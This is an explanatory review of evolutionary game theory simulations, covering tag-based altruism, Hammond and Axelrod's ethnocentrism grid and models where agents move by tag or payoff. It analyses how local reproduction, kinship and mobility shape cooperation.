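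Small groups need enough meetings to become established. With two chances to help per generation instead of three, the rate of helping was 4.3%, probably for the reason given above for small groups in a mixed population. Even with three chances, a member of a group of five meets another member as a potential recipient only about 0.12 times per generation. As the cost of helping rose, helping stayed above 73% up to a cost of 0.3, fell to 25% at 0.5, and almost disappeared at 0.6.

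### When egoists can carry the tag

In these simulations, tolerance could not fall below zero, so two agents with identical tags always helped each other. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) repeated the simulations but let tolerance fall just below zero, which produced agents that never helped anyone. The rate of helping dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%. Agents with the same tag could now follow different rules for cooperating, so the tag no longer predicted behaviour. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that the original model had assumed cooperation between similar agents rather than explained it.

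In a reply published alongside the criticism, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod confirmed the result but rejected the conclusion. They attributed the collapse to mutations that were strongly biased towards never helping. The settings suggest that such mutations were at least common. Mutations in tolerance had a standard deviation of 0.01, so in a cluster with a tolerance of 0.010, about 16% of them would turn an agent into an egoist. One offspring in ten mutates in tolerance, so a population of 100 would produce one or two new egoists per generation. When the three weakened the bias, or used a separate yes-or-no trait for never helping, cooperation emerged again, although its extent depended on the number of meetings, the cost of helping and other details.

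Both sides agreed that egoists can invade any particular cooperative tag group. Riolo and colleagues argued that this does not determine how much the whole population cooperates, because another tag group with more reliable helpers can grow while the invaded one dies out. The overall level of cooperation depends on whether new cooperative groups form faster than egoists ruin existing ones. McAvity and colleagues cite later work that supports this view, showing that cooperation can predominate if tags mutate faster than strategies, even when agents with the same tag are free to refuse each other. In their reply, Riolo and colleagues added that tags that are hard to copy, such as a language or an accent, may keep egoists out for longer.

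The 73.6% therefore depends on an assumption that most real tags would not satisfy, since people who wear the same badge can refuse to help each other. The 1.48% is no more general, because it comes from one way of generating egoists. The exchange supports the narrower claim that a tag promotes cooperation only while something keeps renewing its link with helping.

### Why a loose link works better

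Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, modelled agents that either help or refuse to help those with their own tag, and never help anyone else. When tag and strategy were only loosely coupled, many tags ("beard colours") coexisted and altruism persisted, even if agents were only slightly more likely to interact with relatives than with strangers. Altruism was lost when offspring always inherited tag and strategy together, because the dynamics became unstable.

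When strategy and colour are tightly linked, helpers cannot escape a colour that egoists have invaded. Suppose that only 30% of red agents still help. If the link is looser, a red helper occasionally has a green offspring that also helps. When green is rare, few egoists are green, so the offspring's descendants form a green group made up almost entirely of helpers. The group grows until green egoists appear too, but by then helpers may have moved on to another colour. Having more colours gives helpers more chances to do this, which is consistent with Jansen and van Baalen's model, where cooperation increases with the number of tags.

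The link between tag and helping can also be too loose, because the same process gives egoists new colours. If offspring received their tags at random, helpers would be equally common among all colours and ρ would be zero. Flaig and Houy (2021) tested this extreme in a grid simulation in *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels*. When benefits were high, agents that helped only their own tag predominated if offspring inherited their parent's tag, while universal cooperators predominated if tags were random.

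Helping based on tags tends to eliminate the variety in tags that it depends on, a problem known as Crozier's paradox. Agents with a common tag find more partners that will help them, so the tag tends to become even more common. Once everyone carries it, it no longer distinguishes helpers from egoists, and only mutation or some other source of new tags can restore variety.

Sorting by tag helps cooperators when a colour is new and has very few carriers. The first green helpers, for example, gain almost nothing if they meet other agents at random, since nearly all their partners are of another colour. If they interact mostly with relatives, they benefit immediately from helping, before any egoist has acquired the colour.

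## Clusters of one tag that grow by local reproduction

When offspring settle beside their parents, agents interact mostly with relatives. Hammond and Axelrod (2006) simulated such a population in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*. The agents never move and have no preferences about their neighbours, yet the grid divides into single-tag regions and most agents become ethnocentric.

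### Immigration, interaction, reproduction and death

The grid has 50 by 50 sites and no edges, so every site has four neighbours. An agent inherits three traits: its tag, which is one of four colours, whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and whether it helps neighbours of other colours. The last two give the four strategies described earlier. No rule ties colour to strategy, so a red egoist can receive help from red neighbours.

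The grid starts empty, and each period has four stages. First, an immigrant with random traits arrives at a random vacancy. Next, each pair of adjacent agents plays the donation game once. Each agent's chance of reproducing starts the period at 12%, falls by one percentage point when it gives help, and rises by three when it receives help. Then, in random order, each agent with a vacancy next to it gets one chance to reproduce. The offspring takes the vacant site and inherits its parent's traits, each of which has a 0.5% chance of mutating. Finally, each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

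An ethnocentric agent whose four neighbours are ethnocentric and of its own colour has a 20% chance of reproducing. An egoist among egoists has a 12% chance, but an egoist in that ethnocentric agent's place has a 24% chance.

Early immigrants land far apart, and their descendants fill the sites around them, so after 100 periods the grid contains scattered patches, each of a single colour, which later meet. Hammond and Axelrod ran the model ten times for 2,000 periods and averaged the last 100 periods. By then 76% of agents were ethnocentric, 13% were universal cooperators, 9% were egoists and 2% helped only outsiders. Agents chose to help 74% of the time.

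Although 89% of agents help somebody, only 74% of the possible acts of help occur, because ethnocentric agents refuse neighbours of other colours. In a later reanalysis, which reprogrammed the model and averaged 100 runs, 80% of neighbours shared a tag. Ethnocentric agents make up 76% of the population, so they account for 76% × 0.8, or 61%, of the possible acts of help. Universal cooperators account for another 13%, which brings the total to the observed 74%. If the four colours are about equally common, random placement would give a same-tag share of 25%. The grid then scores 0.73 on the scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than Schelling's board did with a threshold of one half.

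### What local reproduction and tags each contribute

Hammond and Axelrod compared the full model with versions that lacked local interaction and reproduction, tags, or both. Without the local rules, agents met random partners.

| Version | Agents that help somebody | Choices to help |
|---|---|---|
| No tags, random partners | 5% | 5% |
| Tags, random partners | 22% | 15% |
| No tags, local | 74% | 75% |
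| Tags, local | 89% | 74% |
| No tags, local, doubled cost | 14% | 14% |
| Tags, local, doubled cost | 68% | 56% |

Local interaction and reproduction are enough for cooperation at the standard cost, but tags alone are not. In the reanalysis, 80% of agents are cooperators on the grid without tags, compared with 12% when each agent meets one random partner per period and 3% when it meets four. Adding tags to the grid changes whom agents help but hardly changes how often they help.

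Tags make a big difference when a helper loses two points instead of one. The ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain (c/b) rises from one third to two thirds, so cooperators need much stronger assortment. Agents that help every neighbour give too much help to egoists, while ethnocentric agents help only the egoists of their own colour. Hammond and Axelrod found that at least half the population still helps when c/b is up to 47% without tags and up to 78% with them.

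In these comparisons, the rules for interaction and reproduction change together, but Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011), in *Ethnocentrism Maintains Cooperation, but Keeping One's Children Close Fuels It*, changed only the placement of offspring. Agents still interacted with their four neighbours, but a parent tried up to four random sites anywhere on the grid and had no offspring if it found no vacancy. Cooperation then failed to develop, with or without tags. When offspring were placed next door, cooperation developed equally well with and without tags for about 300 periods, roughly the time the grid takes to fill. After that, it held steady with tags and declined without them. The gap exceeded 40 percentage points when the benefit was twice the cost. When the benefit was four times the cost, there was no decline and the gap was less than ten points.

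Kaznatcheev and Shultz conclude that tags maintain cooperation but do not create it. The point at which tags become useful supports this conclusion. While the grid is mostly empty, a cooperator's neighbours are nearly all its own descendants, so it doesn't need tags to choose among them until regions with different tags meet.

Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, reports that more cooperation evolves when groups are dropped from the model. This is plausible when the cost of helping is low, because ethnocentric agents refuse to help about a fifth of their neighbours and lose the benefits of cooperating with them. In simulations with only one strategy, the grid supported about 1,700 universal cooperators, 1,600 ethnocentric agents or 660 egoists. But the result cannot hold at every cost, because when the cost of helping was doubled, Hammond and Axelrod's agents helped four times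 as often with tags as without them.

Bausch also varied the geography of reproduction and found that small changes greatly altered the chance of ethnocentric behaviour. He attributes ethnocentrism in the model to settings where agents are very likely to meet close relatives, rather than to local interaction itself.

*Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004) describes an earlier variant of the model, in which cooperation depended heavily on where offspring were placed. This variant kept 2,000 agents on the 2,500 sites by removing agents at random after each round of births, and placed each surviving offspring in the vacancy nearest its parent, however far away. Offspring could therefore end up further from their parents than in the later model, and the population relied much more on tags. Agents cooperated 91% of the time when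 they could distinguish four tags, but only 16% when all tags looked alike, although the benefit was still three times the cost. Halving the vacancies pushed offspring further away and reduced cooperation from 91% to 60%. Placing offspring at random reduced it to 0.1%.

### At the border between two colours

Hammond and Axelrod attribute the success of ethnocentric agents to their advantage where a region of them borders a region of egoists of another colour. Neither side helps the other, but ethnocentric agents receive help from others in their own region and egoists do not. When a site on the border becomes vacant, the ethnocentric agents around it are therefore more likely to fill it.

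On an otherwise full grid, a straight border between red ethnocentric agents and blue egoists moves into blue territory because red gains more sites than it loses. When a red agent on the border dies, three red agents and one blue agent surround the vacancy. The red agent behind it has three red neighbours left and an 18% chance of reproducing, the two red agents to the sides have a 16% chance each, and the blue egoist has a 12% chance. If one of them fills the site, it is the blue agent about 19% of the time. When a blue agent on the border dies, one red agent with an 18% chance competes with three egoists that have 12% each, and it wins about 34% of the time.

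| Red side | Blue side | Blue takes a vacated red site | Red takes a vacated blue site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Egoist | 19% | 34% |
| Universal cooperator | Egoist | 20% | 30% |
| Ethnocentric | Universal cooperator | 24% | 27% |
| Ethnocentric | Ethnocentric | 27% | 27% |

Universal cooperators also drive back egoists of another colour. They help the egoists across the border, but the help they exchange among themselves is worth more. This advantage nearly disappears when the cost of helping doubles. Blue egoists then take 23% of vacated red sites, and red cooperators take 26% of vacated blue ones. When the red agents are ethnocentric instead, the figures are 22% and 30%. The cooperators' narrow advantage is consistent with the collapse of cooperation at that cost when agents cannot see tags.

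Ethnocentric agents advance against universal cooperators because they gain three points in every contact across the border, while their neighbour loses one. This small advantage exists only where colours meet. Simulations that allow only two strategies at a time also favour ethnocentric agents at the standard cost. Universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents each hold egoists to 10% of the population or less when paired with them, but ethnocentric agents outnumber universal cooperators by five to one when the two compete.

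It also explains why the outcome takes time to emerge. In 50 runs of the full model, universal cooperators led early in 16, ethnocentric agents led from early on in 16, and neither had a clear early lead in the other 18. The two strategies behave identically towards agents of their own colour, so which one spreads first depends largely on which immigrants arrive early. Once the grid had filled, ethnocentric agents led in all 50 runs.

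Kaznatcheev and Shultz disagree with the idea that ethnocentric agents drive universal cooperators out. They point out that cooperation also declines on a full grid without tags, where there are no ethnocentric agents. They argue that unconditional cooperators decline on a crowded grid anyway, and that ethnocentric agents escape this decline by living partly off the cooperators' help. This seems right when the cost of helping is high. But at the standard cost, universal cooperators do very well in the two-strategy simulations as long as ethnocentric agents are absent, so competition with ethnocentric agents must account for most of their decline at that cost.

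The border does not protect ethnocentric agents from egoists of their own colour. A red egoist born in a red ethnocentric region has more offspring than its neighbours, but those offspring are mostly egoists and settle beside it, forming a patch. As the patch grows, its inner members are surrounded by egoists and reproduce no faster than an agent without neighbours. A red region with many such patches also grows more slowly than a blue region with few, and eventually loses ground to it. Axelrod and colleagues describe ethnocentric agents of one tag as suppressing egoists of the other tags, which works only while several tags survive.

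### The tag as a sign of kinship

The reanalysis traced every agent's ancestry and counted two agents as relatives if they descended from the same immigrant. It divided contacts between neighbours as follows.

| | Same tag | Different tag |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 71% | 3.5% |
| Not relatives | 9% | 17% |

Relatives make up 89% of an agent's same-tag neighbours, and 95% of its relatives share its tag. An ethnocentric agent therefore refuses most unrelated neighbours and almost never refuses a relative. Parents and offspring make up 43% of an agent's neighbours and share its tag 99.5% of the time. Hammond and Axelrod called tags weak and possibly deceptive indicators of relatedness, but on their grid tags indicate it fairly accurately.

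Axelrod and colleagues measured Hamilton's relatedness in their variant, and their figures look much less impressive. After 2,000 periods, relatedness was 0.33 between same-tag neighbours and about zero between neighbours with different tags. These results are compatible with the reanalysis, although the two models differ in detail. Two descendants of the same immigrant may be separated by many generations and mutations. Hamilton's measure also counts only similarity beyond the population average, so when most of the population already helps its own tag, sharing that trait adds little to the relatedness of two neighbours.

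Relatedness between same-tag neighbours was much higher after 25 generations, at 0.63. Axelrod and colleagues attribute the later fall to the growth of the clusters. Agents inside a large cluster receive the most help and have the most offspring, but few vacancies are nearby, so offspring settle further from their parents. Relatedness levelled off near one third, the value of c/b at which helping same-tag neighbours just breaks even. Very successful clusters therefore reduce the relatedness that helped them grow, and some egoists survive.

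The reanalysis also made the tag a less reliable sign of descent. If offspring change colour at birth 30% of the time, universal cooperators overtake ethnocentric agents, because ethnocentric agents then refuse to help many of their own offspring. At 60%, even agents that help only outsiders do better than ethnocentric ones. Misperception of colour has to be severe to have a similar effect. Universal cooperators take over if ethnocentric agents wrongly refuse half of their same-colour neighbours, but in Hammond and Axelrod's simulations an error rate of 10% reduced the proportion of helpful choices only from 74% to 69%.

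When agents could recognise relatives directly, those that helped only relatives made up 76% of the population and ethnocentric agents fell to 16%. The gap shrank to less than ten percentage points when there were 36 tags instead of four. With 36 tags, unrelated immigrants seldom share one, so helping one's own tag becomes almost the same as helping relatives. Agents that recognised relatives also did well without a grid, when partners met at random. They were about as common as egoists, at 39% and 36%, and they reached 64% when agents lived longer and reproduced more slowly.

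The reanalysis concludes that the model is a case of simple kin selection and that "ethnocentrism" is a misleading name for the behaviour that evolves. It is right about the mechanism, because ethnocentric agents succeed only while their tag picks out relatives. Its competition between ethnocentric agents and agents that recognise relatives directly is less decisive, because the modeller gave the second kind nearly perfect knowledge of ancestry. Animals usually have to judge kinship from cues such as scent, and a colour that runs in families is one such cue. The objection to the name is stronger for people, because their ethnic or national groups consist largely of strangers, and a model in which 89% of same-tag neighbours are relatives does little to explain why anyone would favour strangers from their own group.

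### Same-tag partners without local reproduction

If tag sorting were enough, the reason agents meet others with their own tag should not matter. The reanalysis tested this by removing the grid and letting agents choose partners from the whole population, with a higher weight on partners with the same tag. With four equally common tags, a weight of 3 means that half of an agent's partners share its tag, and a weight of 10 raises this to 77%.

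| Tags | Weight on same tag | Same-tag partners, if tags are equally common | Ethnocentric | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 16% | 63% |
| 4 | 10 | 77% | 11% | 59% |
| 10 | 9 | 50% | 21% | 54% |
| 10 | 100 | 92% | 14% | 43% |
| 100 | 99 | 50% | 37% | 27% |

In the second row, agents meet their own tag almost as often as on the grid, where the same-tag share is 80%. But only 11% are ethnocentric, compared with about three-quarters there. Raising the weight makes ethnocentric agents rarer, as expected when tag and strategy are not linked. Egoists also become slightly rarer, but this does not help cooperation. The share of agents that help only outsiders rises from 15% to 25%, because they now meet few outsiders and behave almost like egoists.

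The number of tags matters more than the weight. Half of an agent's partners share its tag in the first, third and fifth rows, yet ethnocentric agents become more common across these rows as the number of tags rises. With 100 tags, few agents share a given tag, and those that do are likely to be a cluster of relatives.

Even on a grid, ethnocentric agents need a small neighbourhood to dominate. They were most successful with six neighbours, when they made up 77% of the population. With 16 neighbours, they tied with egoists at 48%. On a ring where each agent interacted with its nearest neighbours, ethnocentric agents were the most common type with up to 12 neighbours. Replacing 5% of the links with random ones raised this limit to 20, but replacing half of them lowered it to six. These limits probably arise because an agent has only a few close relatives, who make up a smaller share of a larger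 neighbourhood. Most people deal with far more than 20 others, so the model describes a small circle of family and neighbours better than it describes a society.

### Birth beside the parent and choice of neighbours

Schelling's board and Hammond and Axelrod's grid both end with about 80% same-tag neighbours. An observer who saw only the colours could not tell whether agents had moved there by choice or been born there. Schelling's warning against inferring preferences from such a map applies even more strongly to Hammond and Axelrod's grid, because its agents have no preferences about neighbours.

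If Schelling's agents could not see colours, they would have no reason to move and the board would stay mixed. On the reproduction grid, colours would still form regions, because a red parent would still have red offspring next door. Seeing colours there affects whom agents help, and therefore which regions expand.

How a cluster forms also affects what a same-tag neighbour is likely to do. On the reproduction grid, a red agent's red neighbour is usually a relative and has probably inherited the same strategy, whereas a red agent that moves into a red area on Schelling's board may come from anywhere.

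Shuffling the strategies among all the red agents on the reproduction grid would not change the map of colours. But red egoists would then reproduce faster than red ethnocentric agents until births rebuilt the clusters of relatives.

Relocation could have a similar effect. When a red agent moves from one red region to another, its share of same-tag neighbours can stay the same even though it no longer lives near its relatives. In Kaznatcheev and Shultz's model, offspring were similarly separated from their relatives because they were scattered over the grid at birth, and cooperation failed even when agents could see each other's tags.

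## Cooperation when agents move according to tag

*Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation* (Ichinose, Saito and colleagues, 2015) adds cooperation to Schelling's movement by tag. Agents on the reproduction grid never leave their birthplace, but these agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and move away if they dislike the neighbours' tags. They also copy successful neighbours, so both the willingness to help agents with a given tag and the preference for living near them can spread or die out.

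### A threshold that can evolve

The grid has 50 by 50 sites and no edges. Its 2,250 agents, half green and half red, fill 90% of the sites. They start in random positions and never change colour, and none are born or die. Each agent has a chance of helping agents with its own tag, a chance of helping agents with the other tag, and a preference η (eta) between −1 and 1.

A positive η is a threshold like Schelling's. An agent with η = 0.4 moves if fewer than 40% of its neighbours share its tag. A negative η applies the threshold to the other tag, so an agent with η = −0.4 moves if fewer than 40% of its neighbours have the other tag. An agent with η = 0 never moves. The starting values are random, so about half of the agents initially prefer neighbours with the other tag.

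Two agents that help each other earn 1 each, and two that refuse earn nothing. An agent that refuses a helper earns 1 + b, and the helper earns nothing. Here b is the temptation to defect, whereas in the donation game it was the benefit of being helped. A donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 corresponds to a temptation of 0.5, because refusing a helper earns 50% more than helping one (3 instead of 2). But the donation game is harsher, since an agent that helps a refuser loses 1 instead of earning nothing.

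At each step, a randomly chosen agent plays with its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares, and they play with theirs. The agent copies the three traits of whoever earned the highest total payoff, itself included, with small random changes. It then compares its neighbours' tags with its η and, if it is discontented, moves to a random vacant square anywhere on the grid. A generation consists of 2,250 such steps. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 10,000 generations for each setting and averaged the results over the last 1,000 generations.

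An agent copies a neighbour's traits whatever the neighbour's tag, but keeps its own tag, so a tag does not indicate descent as it does on the reproduction grid. Copying makes neighbours' strategies alike, and movement can also bring together agents with the same tag.

Ichinose and colleagues measured segregation by the share of an agent's neighbours with the same tag, counting an agent without neighbours as zero. This hardly matters when 90% of sites are full, but at the 10% density they also tested, about 43% of randomly placed agents would have no neighbours, which lowers the score even if sorting is unchanged.

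At the start, half of the agents help only those with their own tag and half help only those with the other tag. Egoists and universal cooperators can appear only gradually, because a typical mutation changes an agent's probability of helping by about 0.0001.

### Clusters, a maze, and clusters again

The outcome changes several times as the temptation to defect rises.

| Temptation | Whom agents help | Arrangement of tags |
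|---|---|---|
| 0 | Their own tag | One-colour clusters |
| Above 0, up to 0.26 | Increasingly the other tag | Increasingly mixed, with a maze at 0.26 |
| Above 0.26, up to 0.42 | First the other tag, later their own | One-colour clusters |
| Above 0.42 | No clear pattern | Disorder |

Agents that help the other tag need neighbours unlike themselves, but on a full grid with two tags they can have at most six out of eight on average. A chessboard gives each agent four. Stripes one agent wide give six, because only the two neighbours in an agent's own stripe share its tag. This is probably why the mixed pattern looks like a maze. An agent that helps its own tag can have eight partners in a cluster of that tag, and such a cluster is easier to form. Helping one's own tag therefore wins when there is no temptation.

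As the temptation rises, refusers do better inside these clusters. Ichinose and colleagues explain the spread of helping the other tag as a way to avoid refusers. The starting strategies may also contribute. An agent that helps only the other tag refuses to help its own, so in a one-colour cluster it behaves like an egoist and can spread for the same reason.

Above a temptation of 0.26, helping the other tag no longer keeps refusers out, and partway through a run the population switches to helping its own tag. Clusters form again, and refusers survive only at their edges. Above 0.42, clustering no longer gives agents an advantage. Even at a temptation of 1, agents help their own tag more than 39% of the time and the other tag more than 37% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the grid, which lets helpers support one another locally. But the starting population would help each tag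 50% of the time, so some of this help may be left over from the start.

Runs with the same settings can end differently depending on the agents' initial arrangement. At a temptation of 0.1, 91 of 100 runs ended in segregation. Averaging over such runs can make it seem that agents help both tags moderately often, when in most runs they help one tag and refuse the other.

Traulsen and Claussen had already found strong segregation between tags on a grid in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation* (2004), and Ichinose and colleagues compare their maze with a pattern in that paper. Agents in the earlier model could not move, so neither pattern requires movement.

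### How much the evolved threshold resembles Schelling's

In every segregated outcome, the average η was above 0.4, so agents moved, on average, when more than 60% of their neighbours had the other tag. The researchers compare this with Schelling's finding that a demand of about one third can produce segregation.

The likeness may not mean much. An agent inside a one-colour cluster stays put whether its threshold is 10% or 90%, so copying successful neighbours there does not favour any particular value. Positive thresholds drawn at random average 50% anyway. The result supports the narrower conclusion that preferences for one's own tag prevailed over preferences for the other tag and were strong enough to maintain clusters.

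In mixed outcomes, η settled around −0.15. Ichinose and colleagues take this to mean that agents definitely prefer very mixed neighbourhoods, but the agents require little mixing. An agent with eight neighbours moves only if fewer than two have the other tag, so it stays even where six of the eight share its own.

Schelling took his agents' preferences as given. The researchers also suggest a reason for them, which is that people may gather with others like them because it gives them more opportunities to cooperate. The model shows that such a preference can spread this way, but it doesn't test whether real residents acquired theirs for that reason.

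### Movement that ignores tags

To find out what tags contribute, Ichinose and colleagues let agents move to random vacancies with a fixed probability, whatever their neighbours' tags. They compared the fraction of possible acts of help that took place, which is the chance of helping a same-tag neighbour times the share of neighbours with the same tag, plus the chance of helping an other-tag neighbour times the remaining share. An ethnocentric population scores 0.5 if half of neighbours share a tag and 0.9 if 90% do.

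At a temptation of 0.1, occasional random movement increased cooperation slightly, but cooperation stayed well below its level with tag-guided movement. When the probability of moving was at most 0.3, agents that helped only the other tag won. Part of the advantage of tag-guided movement comes from the measure itself, because ethnocentric agents help more often when they have fewer outsiders around them. Universal cooperators would score 1 however the agents were arranged, but the model starts without them.

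The advantage of tag-guided movement also depends on the setting. Cooperation and segregation were high only when agents filled at least about 80% of the grid. Large mutations in η made agents move so much that clusters broke up. When agents took 24 neighbours into account instead of eight, mixed patterns became more common at every level of temptation.

With three or four tags, random neighbours usually have different tags, so strategies that helped other tags won when temptation was low. Clusters formed only at temptations between 0.3 and 0.5, where they were stronger than with two tags. A temptation of 0.5 corresponds to the standard cost in Hammond and Axelrod's model, which also had four tags.

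*The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* (De, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) added random movement and memory of earlier encounters to Hammond and Axelrod's model. In each period, every agent moved to a random vacancy with probability m. Some agents responded to a neighbour's group, and others to how that neighbour had last treated them.

Without movement, 75% of agents responded to groups after 30,000 periods, and most were ethnocentric. When m was above 0.02, about 80% of agents responded to individuals, and about 70% of these played tit for tat, copying what the partner had done to them last time. Agents live for about ten periods on average, so an m of 0.02 means one move per five lifetimes. When m was above 0.1, or about one move per lifetime, most agents defected.

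Random movement weakened ethnocentric agents in two ways. It reduced the clustering of tags, so agents met more outsiders, and members of the same group became less likely to have the same strategy.

De and colleagues also compared American states. In states where more residents had been born elsewhere, people agreed less often that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65) and were more likely to express interest in other cultures (0.61). These correlations fit the model, but mobile states differ from settled ones in many other ways, and views on buying American are only a distant proxy for refusing to help an outsider. The researchers warn that mobility may not reduce ethnocentrism if people move mainly to live among their own group, as agents do in the model by Ichinose and colleagues.

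### Leaving a bad partner

An agent can also respond to its payoff instead of its neighbours' tags. The payoff depends on whether the neighbours help. Athena Aktipis proposed a very simple rule of this kind in 2004. As she describes it in *How to Walk Away*, an agent stays with a partner that cooperates and leaves one that does not. Pairs of cooperators last, while pairs that include an exploiter break up, so exploiters spend more time alone.

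The rule sorts agents by strategy without tags, memory of past partners or any way to recognise a cooperator in advance. In Aktipis's simulations of a spatial prisoner's dilemma, it outperformed tit for tat and needed fewer initial cooperators to invade a population of exploiters. She later applied the idea to groups, whose members leave if the proportion of cooperators falls below a threshold. Groups of cooperators then grew larger and lasted longer than groups of defectors.

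Leaving an exploiter is enough of a penalty only if the exploiter takes long enough to find its next victim. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, two cooperators who stay together each earn 2 per round. An exploiter earns 3 in its first round with a cooperator, who then leaves. If the exploiter always spends one round alone before finding another cooperator, it averages 1.5 per round, less than the cooperators. If it finds one immediately, it earns 3 every round. Leaving can therefore be less effective in a crowded world, where exploiters may find new victims sooner.

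Leaving can also be a mistake when a reliable partner defects by accident, because the agent gives up a good partnership and may have to search for another. Premo and Brown (2018) simulated such errors in a model in the CoMSES library. They found that natural selection can favour forgiving a partner over leaving, depending on population density, how often errors occur and how far offspring disperse.

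### Moving to where cooperation pays

Aktipis's agents react to what has already happened, while those in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (Helbing and Yu, 2009) look for a better site. The grid has 49 by 49 sites and no edges, and in the main comparison half the sites are empty. An agent plays with its four nearest neighbours and earns 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.3 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector.

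Before each move, the agent calculates what it would earn at every vacancy within five squares in any direction, an area of 121 sites. It moves to the best one if it would earn more there. It then copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. Helbing and Yu added random disturbances to make cooperation difficult. In each step, each agent's strategy had a 5% chance of being reset, and 95% of the resets produced a defector.

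With these disturbances, copying alone left almost no cooperators, and movement alone produced large clusters of defectors. Together, they produced clusters of cooperators with a few defectors at the edges. To see why, the researchers placed one defector in the middle of a cluster of cooperators. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 5.2, while each of those neighbours earns at most 3, so they copy it. A defector at the edge that touches two cooperators earns at most 2.8, which is less than a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns, so it copies the cooperator.

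Without movement, defection spread from the middle to the whole cluster. With movement, cooperators close enough to the cluster's boundary could leave, and the cluster split into several smaller ones. The defectors ended up at their edges, where many became cooperators.

In another experiment, every agent was a defector at first, and agents relocated at random 5% of the time. In each step, about one defector in 400 became a cooperator by chance, while almost one cooperator in 20 became a defector. In one run, defection prevailed for almost 20,000 steps. Then a few neighbouring agents happened to become cooperators at the same time, and cooperation quickly spread through the population. All 50 runs eventually reached a high level of cooperation, though the time this took varied widely. When the chance of a disturbance was 10% or 20%, the shift to cooperation often came within 200 steps.

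The weak point is that agents can preview payoffs, without penalty, at dozens of places they have never visited. *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2011) criticises the need for such knowledge and bases movement only on the outcome of previous interactions, as Aktipis did.

### Tags as a guide to trustworthy groups

Tags can also guide movement without influencing whom agents help. *Evolution of cooperation and trust in an N-player social dilemma game* (Dhakal, Chiong and colleagues, 2022) simulated 1,000 agents in groups that initially had ten members each. Agents learned to trust a tag if they earned high payoffs in groups where it was common, and left a group if their average trust in its members' tags fell below 0.5. They decided whether to cooperate by imitating others, regardless of tags.

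More than 65% of agents cooperated at every cost the researchers tested. But tags stayed evenly spread across the groups, because agents had no preference for their own tag. Agents that chose a new group at random cooperated about as much as agents that took trust into account, so tags seem to have had little effect on which group agents chose. When agents always chose the most trusted group, cooperation fell to between 41% and 50%. Agents crowded into a few large groups, leaving many groups with only two members.

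The imitation rule may partly explain the high level of cooperation. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, and an agent with the lowest possible payoff had only a 73% chance of copying one with the highest, while an agent with the highest still had a 27% chance of copying one with the lowest. Such weak selection gives defectors little opportunity to spread, whatever the cost of cooperating.

Dhakal and colleagues say that earlier work had not used tags to direct migration, overlooking the model by Ichinose and colleagues. They also cite a study by Hadzibeganovic and Xia in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems*, in which agents' mobility depended on their circumstances. The agents had the usual four strategies towards tags and interacted in mobile networks with variable resources. *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags* (Jeong, Hadzibeganovic and Yu, 2021) cites earlier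 work on populations that were both mobile and open to immigrants, in which the immigration rate alone predicted the share of ethnocentric agents fairly well under different kinds of mobility.

Reputation is a better guide to a neighbourhood than a fixed tag because it depends on what agents have done. *Evolution of Cooperation Driven by Reputation-Based Migration* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2012) models agents that earn reputation by cooperating and tend to leave neighbourhoods where reputations are low. This migration promoted cooperation when the population was fairly dense and the temptation to defect was not very large.

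### When defectors can follow

Mobility also helps defectors. Gibbons and colleagues describe a 1993 analysis by Enquist and Leimar in which free riders moved quickly from one cluster of cooperators to the next and exploited each without consequences. Gibbons and colleagues object that the analysis considered individual agents and overlooked how a whole cluster might resist invasion.

*Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013) models mobility and cooperation evolving together. Cooperators can use mobility to escape defectors and form clusters, and defectors can use it to catch cooperators. Natural selection maintained cooperation, with defectors continually chasing cooperators.

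Random movement separates cooperators from one another, which reduces strategy assortment. *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game* (2015) distinguishes movement in which everyone is equally likely to leave and enter a group, which makes groups more alike, from movement away from poor conditions, which can make groups differ. Cooperators leave a group full of defectors more often than the defectors do, because they earn less there.

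Cooperators also need to outnumber defectors near vacancies. Helbing and Yu found that a vacancy inside a cooperative cluster was more likely to go to a cooperator as long as cooperators outnumbered defectors within the search distance. A cooperating newcomer strengthens the cluster and gives the others a reason to stay. A defector is equally attracted to the vacancy, but its arrival causes departures and changes of strategy that soon destroy the cluster.

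Movement by tag does not provide this protection on its own. A green helper surrounded by green egoists has a same-tag share of 100%, so it never moves under a threshold rule. A green egoist among red agents moves until it has enough green neighbours, and may well settle beside green helpers. In the 2015 model, egoistic behaviour remains at the edges of clusters because agents copy successful neighbours. If agents kept their strategies for life, the movement rule would not separate helpers from egoists of the same colour.

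### Empty sites that stay empty

In all these grid models, agents can move to empty sites. *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* instead treats empty sites as permanently uninhabitable, like destroyed habitat, and has no tag-guided movement. The researchers kept the number of empty sites constant and varied how often they were adjacent. Agents in the simulations imitated the strategies of others they had played with.

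The agents play the snowdrift game instead of the donation game. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would gain a benefit b if somebody cleared the road at a total cost of c. If both shovel, they split the cost and each earn b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither does, both earn nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a driver earns 2.5 for shovelling together, 2 for shovelling alone, 3 for letting the other do it, and 0 if neither shovels. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. In a large population without tags and with random meetings, cooperators and defectors therefore coexist, and 80% cooperate with these payoffs.

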